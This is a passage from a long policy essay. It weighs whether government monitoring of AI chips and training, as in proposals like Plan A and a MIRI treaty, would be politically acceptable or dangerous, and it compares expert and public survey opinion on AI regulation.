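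He arrives at three restrictions on freedom: heavier regulation of the chip industry, perhaps a temporary tax on consumer hardware, and no new open-weight models. He calls these "substantial" but regards them as ordinary regulation, far smaller than what the critics describe.

Alexander argues that the loss of freedom would be small, but he doesn't argue that voters would agree, and he cites no polls. He expects Plan A to remain outside respectable political debate until 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be too obvious for the government to miss. Anyone who infers from his argument that monitoring would be easy to sell has to defend that claim themselves.

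### From a small cost to an easy sale

Voters often reject measures that burden them only slightly and tolerate much more burdensome ones, so the argument that monitoring would be easy to sell needs evidence about voters at each step.

The inspections, identity checks and payment records in premise 1 exist, but the argument also needs people to accept them. The fact that people haven't abolished them doesn't show this, and many have probably never thought about what their bank reports. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds income tax, the war on drugs and the Covid lockdowns to the list of intrusions that free countries have lived with, but he would like to roll many such intrusions back. The premise would fail if most people in a survey objected to bank monitoring after it was explained to them. It would also fail if people who accepted such monitoring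 for banks opposed it for sellers of AI chips.

Premise 2 is about the design of the rules, which engineers and lawyers can judge better than survey respondents can. But voters' beliefs about the design matter just as much for the politics. If a survey described a register of AI chips in data centres and most respondents said it would lead to the government watching their own computers, the measure would be hard to sell even if Alexander were right about every technical detail. A survey could also ask half its respondents about American inspectors and the other half about Chinese inspectors, to show how much support depends on who does the checking.

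The evidence for premise 3 is poor. Alexander offers a story he once heard, but can't find the source of, about a Washington insider exasperated with Silicon Valley. Whenever the insider suggested an obvious way to regulate something, the technology people said that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The insider then had to tell them that the government had regulated eggs or milk or something similar that way for fifty years.

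In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Plan A, the technologist Ramez Naam called the proposals "profoundly authoritarian", although he accepted that their authors meant the opposite. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thought reactions depended partly on how much people feared that governments would abuse their power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was more divided. He credited the authors with trying to avoid concentrating power, and said he was not confident that AI was a normal technology but would join the critics if he were.

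These are all technical people or people who work alongside them, but so were most readers of a long scenario about superintelligence. We can conclude from a sample like that that some technical people have the fear, but not that other people lack it.

Mowshowitz also reports a pattern that counts against premise 3. In his experience, people who equate controls on computing with dystopia mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. He has no figures for this. If he is right, the objection comes from doubting the danger, which requires no technical knowledge. A plumber who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has the same reason as Naam to refuse sacrifices to prevent it. To test the premise, a pollster would have to ask technical experts and the general public the same question about government monitoring of AI. If the public were at least as afraid of monitoring as the experts,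 the premise would be false.

Premise 4 has the best support, since large majorities in many polls are worried about AI or want it regulated. But people worry about different things, and someone who mainly fears that governments will use AI to watch people may see a new government database as adding to the problem. Other worried voters may prefer a blunter policy than monitoring. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the simplest solution wins an election campaign, and that a government takeover of the AI companies would win more support than a monitoring agreement with China. If worried people are no more likely than others to support inspections of data centres, the premise could be true without helping the argument.

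The conclusion that monitoring would meet little resistance needs its own test, because people may accept every premise and still dislike the measure when they see it. A conjoint experiment could test whether proposals for AI rules lose noticeably more often when they include inspections and a chip register. If they did, monitoring would be a political burden, but if it made no difference, the conclusion would stand.

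People who design such schemes don't seem to expect them to be easy to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist. Plan A's designers put the chance that something like it happens at 3–15%, according to Timewell (2026). Those doubts concern China, Congress and the companies as well as voters, so on their own they are weak evidence about public opinion. Rules for the United States alone would face fewer obstacles, because they would not need China's agreement or Chinese inspectors. Timewell reports that the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August.

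### The stronger version: monitoring everyone

A bolder version of the argument does without premise 2. In this version, people would accept even being monitored themselves if the danger were clear enough or the benefits large enough.

The best-known source for this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over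 a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world with "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not get rid of those materials. Nor could they deter everyone, since a few people would want to destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. If one person in a million is like that, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. Governments would have to stop each one beforehand, which would mean watching everybody.

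Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output, and that savings from reduced crime might cover the expense.

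Bostrom considers whether people would accept near-total surveillance, and imagines two ways it could come about. Society might drift into it because each step is convenient, or a catastrophe might frighten governments into it. If a few great cities were destroyed, he expects strong public support even for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such undeniable evidence, he warns, the will to act "may never materialize". This is much less encouraging for advocates of monitoring than it may seem, because Bostrom predicts wide support only after a disaster that the monitoring was supposed to prevent.

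Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. He says that building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone worse might later switch it on. Spreading control among several independent bodies might reduce that risk, but he doesn't claim to know how well this would work. The paper reaches no overall judgement on whether more surveillance would be good, and treats the hypothesis as an open question. Bostrom later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The same article reports that he had suggested fitting everyone with a tag.

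Bostrom's case for watching everyone doesn't apply to how frontier AI is trained today. It concerns weapons that anyone could make from materials found everywhere, whereas a frontier model needs thousands of rare and expensive chips. He thinks restricting materials works well against some threats, and chips are the kind of material he means. By his reasoning, governments could track the chips without watching everyone.

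Chip tracking may not always leave voters unaffected. *Introducing Plan A* warns that better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on the sort of computers a university owns. The two countries could then no longer verify their deal, because anyone might be hiding a few such machines. Cheap measures could slow this progress, but Alexander thinks that stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of economic progress. Plan A aims to finish the work within a decade or two, before the problem becomes pressing. Voters who accept chip tracking because it doesn't affect them are therefore relying on the work being finished in time, as well as on the rules themselves.

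*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for domestic bulk surveillance, starts from the low cost of surveillance rather than the risk of catastrophe. Police officers can't stand on every corner, but shop cameras already record much of the street, and AI can search those recordings and phone records for very little money. The author suggests that people might find it impolite to track everyone's location, or that tracking might be "part of a trade most people are willing to make", and would gladly have the local subway use facial recognition to ban the most antisocial riders. The author expects fear of terrorism and war to lead to the technology's adoption, and expects officials to find other uses for it afterward. The essay therefore calls for a second set of watchers to catch officials who abuse it.

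The argument has no survey evidence that most people would accept being tracked in exchange for more safety. Much of it is about why surveillance will spread whether or not people accept it, and people can fail to stop something without having agreed to it. The claim would be false if most people refused to have their movements tracked even after a pollster had described the gains in safety. A poll would test this better if it asked about a real city and police force rather than safety in general.

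Bostrom's prediction is harder to check because pollsters can't measure how people will feel after a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers could give a random half of their respondents a vivid account of an attack and see whether support for surveillance rises, but reading about an attack is not much like living near a city that has suffered one. People who stay silent about surveillance also may not support it. One reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argued that few people dare to defend privacy once the government says it needs the information to stop a hated crime, because others will accuse them of siding with the criminals. If so, support for surveillance should be lower in anonymous questionnaires than in interviews.

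## The argument that monitoring AI would give governments dangerous power

Alexander defended Plan A by comparing its chip rules to the paperwork that pharmacies put up with. Many critics worry more about what a government could later do with the equipment than about the paperwork.

### Power for the state

The AI Futures Project quoted and answered Krier's nine objections to Plan A in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier agrees that a few companies holding too much power is bad, but he argues that states enabled the horrors of the past more often than commerce did. Plan A would let the state shut down 90% of the computing power used for training. It would also give the state network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a data centre's cables so that inspectors can check it. Krier thinks Plan A barely addresses how a government could abuse these tools. Its checks would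 catch a country that cheats on the deal, but he doubts they would stop a government from using the equipment against its own people.

Cost would not stop a government from monitoring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), the taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder.

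Plan A replies that the US government can already see into data centres whenever it wants. The president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, or use export controls to block the release of a model. The public can't see how he makes these decisions. Plan A argues that the taps would spread power, because foreign governments and ordinary people would learn what only the US government can find out today, including the code that trains the AI systems the economy runs on.

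They are right that these legal powers exist, but they are slow and awkward to use. One reader of their response objected that a president who seized a company would lose a lot of political support and might lose in court. Another critic of Plan A pointed out that the government can already compel companies to hand over recorded chatbot conversations, but only if it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. To get other conversations, it would have to lie to the company. With direct access through hardware, the government might not have to persuade anyone.

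Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes a similar point about governments in general. Abusing power usually requires help from many officials and soldiers, and some of them refuse. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse. AI that replaces such people could remove this check, and monitoring equipment that works without a company's cooperation could remove another, the company's ability to refuse.

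One of Plan A's authors conceded in the discussion that the plan gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to do harm. Publication is also a weaker protection in China. Plan A describes a public in both countries that can see what regulators are doing and why, but Krier asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. Friedman adds that the plan treats China as a country where AI would not concentrate power by default. That makes sense if power means leading the world in AI, but it ignores how much AI could strengthen the Party-state at home.

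#### Reading what people ask AI

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay otherwise friendly to Plan A's transparency rules, raises a more specific worry about inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or do work. Plan A would put nearly all inference in data centres where governments could use optical taps to read the text. People who expect AI to run the economy also expect companies to use it to design products and politicians to use it to plan campaigns. If that happens, a government that can read inference could read almost everything that matters.

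Plan A's promise not to keep consumers' conversations covers less than it seems to. The essay reports that the full guarantee would apply to at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, used for relatively weak models. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have neither guarantee. At those limits, about one-millionth of the computing power would have full protection. Plan A has elaborate penalties for a country that leaves the deal, but the essay reports finding none for a government that stays in the deal and drops the privacy promise.

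Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under most of the alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries have leading models and the public sees less. He said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if much more inference had the full guarantee and governments didn't ban new open-weight models. This is a large concession, because it means the plan could work without the features that most alarm people who care about privacy. But another commenter argued that for any plan to share power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the governments in charge keep it, and that they would have every reason to choose that one. Kokotajlo answered that several governments, some of them democracies, are still much less dangerous than one dictator, but he had no way to guarantee that they would choose to share power.

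Some readers thought the complaint was unfair to Plan A, since a government could in theory already spy on anything people send to a commercial chatbot. They thought the main loss would be open-weight models, which few people run at home. The essay's author answered that small companies also run these models on their own servers and sell privacy to customers. As with strong encryption, using such a service doesn't make anyone look suspicious if enough people use it.

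### From chips to home computers and research

Technical readers of Alexander's essay doubted the distinction between AI chips and ordinary ones. One reader runs a powerful home computer built from old server parts, which become affordable as newer ones replace them, and fears that a fixed limit would eventually cover it. Another argued that enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, which is easy to tell apart from household equipment, whereas AI chips are improved versions of something billions of people own.

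A third reader predicted that manufacturers would design a chip just below the legal limit that was as good for AI as possible, and that it would become the cheapest way to train a model. Officials would then have to extend the rules to cover it. To avoid repeating this with the next chip, they would write a definition broad enough to cover almost any computer.

Other readers replied that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors allow three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a police state. Modern AI chips are also specialised, so a developer forced to use graphics cards would pay perhaps ten times as much to train a model. This is a good answer for 2026, but it is weaker for the situation in which Plan A would restrict home computers, because by then ordinary hardware would have become powerful enough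 to matter. Alexander suggests that makers could redesign consumer chips so they can't train AI, but several readers doubted this was possible, since graphics and AI rely mostly on the same kind of arithmetic. If so, the chip would have to be worse at graphics too, or the computer would have to monitor what its owner was doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, faces the same problem with stricter rules. Training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

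These limits weaken as training methods improve. The proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a model needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years an equally capable one needs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that needs a run at the illegal limit today would need one too small to require reporting in a little over four years, since $3^{4.2}$ is about 100. A job that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 14 after six years, assuming the same running time, even if chips never got faster. Anyone could legally keep that many in an unmonitored building.

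Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have little warning of another such invention.

The proposal's designers expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if the trend continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, so they would ban the research that makes training cheaper. Instead of home computers, governments would monitor researchers, gathering intelligence on them, interviewing them and encouraging whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The designers expect this to involve only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few have the necessary skills, and want the measures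 to be non-invasive. But they say the ban might have to expand if other approaches to AI looked promising.

Plan A would instead rely heavily on a duty to publish research, though its regulators would also ban the most dangerous training methods. Mandatory publication would take away much of the profit from inventing better algorithms. This is deliberate, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The duty would burden companies that want to keep their research secret more than individual scientists. But Plan A would still have to slow research enough to keep dangerous training out of reach of ordinary hardware, and companies that lose money by publishing their discoveries have a reason to hide them.

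The treaty's designers admit that governments could abuse central control of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, though a critic could take that surveillance as a warning. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards.

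*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists cases of government surveillance in countries usually considered liberal democracies. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that America's National Security Agency was collecting data from large technology companies under a secret programme called PRISM. The European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2018, but by then a newer British law allowed such collection. Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police forces before it paused its system for police to request footage in 2024.

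These cases are good evidence that governments find new uses for data and that courts and legislatures often respond late. They are weaker evidence about chips, because none of the programmes began as a register of industrial equipment. Barez and colleagues also chose examples of failure and didn't count the monitoring schemes that stayed within their limits, so readers can't tell from their list how often a narrow scheme expands.

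### Chilled speech and dissent

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who wrote a book on chilling effects, describe how surveillance could do harm even if officials never arrested anyone. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid saying or doing something because they fear the consequences of being watched. Schneier and Penney identify four things that strengthen it: surveillance itself, messages or penalties aimed at a particular person, uncertainty, and the authority of whoever is watching. The effects add up, and they expect AI to combine all four.

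Their example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a large intersection recognised his face, and an electronic billboard displayed his name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

They worry most about the long-term effect on moral change. Americans once thought of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana as immoral and illegal, then as moral but illegal, and finally as moral and legal. During the middle stage, people had to break the law, often privately, and show others that nothing terrible followed. A system that detected and punished every offence would have stopped them before they could change anyone's mind.

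The history only partly supports Schneier and Penney, since American countercultures grew in decades when the FBI was opening letters, tapping telephones and paying informants. They answer that those methods needed human analysts and look archaic next to AI. That is plausible, but it also means we can't use the past to judge how strong the effect would be with AI, and they offer no measurement of it.

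Their target is surveillance of the whole population, the most extensive form of monitoring. They want governments to ban facial recognition, protect personal data and regulate AI's most invasive uses. Someone could agree with all of this and still support a chip register. Taps that can read inference are harder to reconcile with these concerns, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, affairs and politics. Uncertainty is part of what makes people cautious, so a tap might change what they ask even if no official read their conversations. The treaty's research ban could have a similar effect on a mathematician who isn't sure whether working on a new idea is legal.

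Governments could carry out the surveillance that Schneier and Penney fear even if they left AI developers alone. As The Argument points out, they can already use AI on the data they collect under programmes set up after the September 2001 attacks, without inspecting any chips. Someone who mainly fears the state's use of AI might therefore want more oversight of that use.

### A cost without a threat

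These dangers look worse to people who don't expect superintelligence. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and people like him who don't. He thinks each side is so baffled by the other's intuition that it can hardly believe the other is serious.

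Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve itself very quickly, escape control and act against people. He thinks the evidence points the other way, because each further gain in ability takes much more computing power than the last. He favours independent audits of AI companies. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone much about the safety of Mythos, a later Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. He expects companies to keep making AI safer because customers want AI they can control, and he would not give up property rights for a plan that mostly gains time. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would first let AI advance to the level of the best human experts, so researchers would spend the extra time studying very capable systems.

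Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but agrees that people who don't should oppose Plan A. The treaty's designers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies drastic action. Whether it does depends on how much of the danger the treaty would remove. If it removed a tenth, it would lower the risk by one percentage point, which a critic would weigh against the chance that the monitoring led to lasting tyranny. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the reduction in risk or the chance of tyranny.

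The AI Futures Project suspects that most of its disagreement with Krier stems from different views on whether superintelligence is real. One reader objected that he firmly expects superintelligence, and that this is partly why he distrusts Plan A. His view makes sense, because control over AI becomes more valuable to a government as AI becomes more capable. So disbelief in superintelligence explains much of the opposition, but not all of it.

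Buterin suggests that the two sides agree now on what would change their minds. They could list events such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic, and promise to consider a slowdown if enough of them happened by a certain date. Both sides could sign, since sceptics don't expect these events and worried people do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could enforce the promise, because AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that would do little harm if the danger never came and would not create an agency that someone could easily misuse. It recommends research on verification technology, which would prepare governments to monitor a deal without giving them the power to do so yet. Bostrom fears that someone else could later switch on a surveillance system, but this concern applies less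 to a prototype than to equipment in every data centre.

### What privacy-protecting designs can answer

Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what information leaves a data centre. Under the record-keeping scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, the government would in many cases get the records only through existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Regulators might require automatic reports only for cases such as very large training runs. Heim and colleagues note that the records would mostly contain information about companies, which privacy laws such as Europe's protect much less strictly than information about people. They still acknowledge the risk of government overreach.

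Other designs would let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a job used, and ways for outside auditors to test a model without receiving a copy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that could work with existing chips. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form, and the equipment would disclose only the facts that both sides had agreed in advance to share. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had rewired it.

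Equipment that can send out only an agreed report is a much better answer to Krier than a promise of good behaviour. If the readable text of people's conversations reaches a government computer, only the law stops an official from reading it. With the restricted equipment, an official who wants more than the report has to change the equipment, and the other country's inspectors may notice.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that ordinary technical faults will sometimes look like cheating, and that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a deliberate violation. Both sides therefore need a procedure for demanding more information, step by step, until they know whether a suspicious report reflects a fault or a violation. This may require disclosing data that would normally stay private, so how much privacy a design protects depends on the procedure,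 including who can start it and on what evidence.

Privacy technology also doesn't limit the power to turn machines off. A government that can shut down a rival company's data centre can threaten the company without learning anything about its customers. Nor can the technology help a researcher whose subject has become illegal, or stop two governments from agreeing to collect more kinds of information, so these problems have to be dealt with by courts, legislatures and voters.

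### Dangerous and unpopular are separate claims

Krier, Schneier and Penney, and the readers who defended their home computers were arguing about what monitoring might do, and they offered no surveys of public opinion on it. Krier's warning would be just as serious if 90% of voters wanted network taps, and voters could reject a chip register even if it were harmless.

Their argument implies a political defeat only if voters distrust monitoring more than they worry about AI. A small group that cared enough might also block a measure. One of Alexander's readers asked why anybody should mind what a few computer hobbyists hate, and another replied that hobbyists presumably vote.

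The two sides' hopes are also in tension. The argument that the public would easily accept monitoring depends on most people hardly noticing it. But the only democratic protection one critic could think of against a more authoritarian version was a public that knew exactly what was happening and chose its politicians accordingly, and he was very pessimistic about getting one. If voters don't notice when a government starts to register chips, they may not notice when it goes further.

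## Whether the public and technical experts really disagree

People on both sides of the monitoring debate think technical people differ from voters. Some think only technical people fear a surveillance state, and others think technical people understand the dangers of AI better. Several research teams have asked experts and the public the same questions, so parts of these claims can be checked. The two groups disagree widely about how much good AI will do. They disagree much less about whether governments should regulate it, though the gap is wider on whether to regulate immediately and whether to ban certain systems altogether.

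### The paired surveys

McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts for the Pew comparison between August and October 2024. They found email addresses for 7,933 conference authors and presenters, but very few answered the first invitations. The team waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card, and the final response rate was 12%. Of the experts who answered, 74% were men, 66% worked at a university and 40% were still students. Nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so the team could not weight the experts' answers as it did the public's.

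The University College London survey of 4,260 researchers allows a looser comparison with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from British polls of 2023, chiefly one by the Office for National Statistics, and put them to researchers in 92 countries in June and July 2024. They found no substantial differences on the major issues between researchers based in Britain and the rest.

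In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The researchers were 6.2% of those invited. Their invitation gave the topic only as AI, so an interest in machine consciousness can't have drawn them in. The questions covered only AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel things, such as pleasure or pain, from its own point of view.

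An older study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), compared the public with students who only marginally count as experts. In April and May 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. The students earned course credit for taking part, which helps to explain their 62% response rate. Most worked in computing while they studied, but only 12% worked directly in AI.

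Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and compared them with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that Bao's team sorted people into types by the risks and benefits they saw, rather than reporting one question at a time.

| Question | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the US positively over 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
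| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | McClain and colleagues |
| Worry more that US regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% | McClain and colleagues |
| Worry more that US regulation will go too far | 28% | 21% | McClain and colleagues |
| The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
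| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| See both high risks and high benefits | 41% | 21% | Bao and colleagues |
| Regulate AI with subjective experience now | 41% | 66% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Developers should never build such AI | 17% | 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Oppose a government ban on such AI | 66% | 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |

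The gap over benefits appears in all four surveys that asked about AI in general, whatever the definition of an expert. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) also found it in how academic AI experts and the public judged 71 short scenarios about AI's future.

But the typical American and the typical expert don't hold opposite views. A third of the public expected equal amounts of good and bad and 16% weren't sure, so only a minority expected AI to affect the country for the worse. Experts are also less optimistic than the 56% suggests. Bao and colleagues classed only 21% of AI scientists as positive and twice as many as ambivalent, meaning they saw both large risks and large benefits.

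The public and technical experts largely agree about what could go wrong with AI. In the British comparison, both groups chose the same three harms most often, which were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less contact between people among the researchers. In the Pew survey, 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were slightly more likely than the public to be highly concerned about inaccurate information (70% against 66%). Only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections.

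Jobs are the main exception. Some 56% of the public were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts.

### Agreement on regulation, and its limits

Similar shares of the public (58%) and experts (56%) feared that regulation would be too weak, and the difference is smaller than the margin of error. Experts were more likely to fear that the government would go too far, but less likely to be unsure. Among those with an opinion, 73% of the public and 67% of experts thought that too little regulation was the bigger worry. The public may be a little keener on regulation than experts, but these differences are much smaller than the 39-point gap over whether AI will be good for the country.

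The Pew question asked people to compare the regulation they wanted with what they expected from the government, so the answers don't show how much regulation anyone wants. A professor who wants companies to publish their test results and a retired teacher who wants to ban chatbots could both answer that the government won't go far enough.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked more directly whether the government should regulate AI. On a five-point scale, the average answers of the public and the computing students differed by 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. The students supported "careful management" of AI more than the public did, by 0.28 points, but they were also much keener on using AI, by 1.17 points.

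The students liked AI much more than the public did but wanted just as much regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that members of the public who expected benefits from AI were more likely to support its use, but expecting benefits did not predict their views on governing it. The student sample was too small for the same analysis. If students think the same way, their enthusiasm gives them no particular reason to oppose rules.

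This weakens a common inference from the polls that an expert who expects great things from AI must want the government not to interfere. It also makes Clark's 2023 contrast between a cautious public and a more hopeful elite a weaker guide to what experts would accept.

The public and researchers agreed less in the survey about AI with subjective experience. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, while researchers were evenly split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. Both groups leaned against a government ban, which 66% of researchers opposed, while the public was 41% against and 31% in favour. More of the public agreed (41%) than disagreed (31%) that developers should never choose to build such systems, but 59% of researchers disagreed. Dreksler and colleagues showed each respondent only seven of fourteen statements, so each figure is based on about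 half the sample, but gaps of around 25 points are still much too large to be due to chance.

However, 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such AI, compared with 70% of the public. Many researchers therefore seem to accept regulation in principle but object to having it now. They had a reason to wait, because their median estimate of the chance that any AI had subjective experience in 2024 was 1%. A researcher who would postpone rules for machines that probably don't exist might still support rules for training runs that companies are already carrying out. These figures are good evidence that experts are warier than the public of bans and early action, but poor evidence about whether experts would accept a register of chips.

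Experts and the public also disagree about how far the government should go to address AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public liked those too, but also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the survey on subjective experience, both groups also wanted the government to act, and the public wanted it to do more.

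### Disagreement among experts

Averaging all experts together hides some differences nearly as large as those between experts and the public. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a good effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Female experts were closer to men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a good effect, than to male experts.

Experts' views differ only modestly by employer. Those at companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to expect AI to have a good effect (63% against 55%), and they trusted companies more. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked about training data, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought AI companies should have to get explicit permission from the creators of texts and images. Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for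 their effects. Industry researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much, but slightly more likely to name job losses as their own main worry.

Most of the researchers in the same survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which matters for proposals like Plan A. The survey didn't define "open source", and some respondents may have meant published code rather than a full model that anyone can download. Still, a ban on new open-weight models would probably meet much more resistance from researchers than a requirement to report training runs.

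Experts disagree most about the chance of catastrophe. In a survey of safety specialists in February 2026, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. In October 2023, the median for people who publish AI papers was 5% on a similar question. Safety specialists may give a higher estimate because they know more about the danger, or because people who already feared it chose that work. The 2023 survey was also taken within a year of ChatGPT's release, so it may not reflect what researchers think today.

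O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that only 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk suggests less alarm, but the figure depends on how the team sorted answers to an open question. Existential risk was one category, at 3.4%. Separate categories covered "alignment and control", the worry that AI won't do what people want (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). One answer could belong to several categories, so the share whose main worry was in this general area lies somewhere between 4% and 12%. Even 12% is well below the nearly 25% who mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. Most researchers worried more about other things, but the famous 3% understates how common concern about losing control of AI was.

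About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can do most of the mental work people can) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). So researchers who come to expect very powerful AI soon won't necessarily support slowing it down.

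#### What the employees' letter shows

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 comes from employees of AI companies, a group that surveys of experts barely reach. About 210 of Pew's 1,013 experts worked at private companies, and few of those companies were probably leading AI developers.

People whose pay depends partly on fast progress signed the letter, which makes it hard to believe that technical people are united against outside restraint. But the signatures don't reliably measure how many technical people agree with the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed, which made it easier for his staff to do the same, and some employees who fully agreed may have preferred not to sign anything.

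The letter also made a modest request, for help building tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Someone can support building such tools without wanting to use them yet, much as many researchers accepted regulating AI with subjective experience at some point but not immediately. The letter is therefore stronger evidence that many company employees would support preparing to monitor and slow AI than that they would support doing so now.

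#### Forecasting panels

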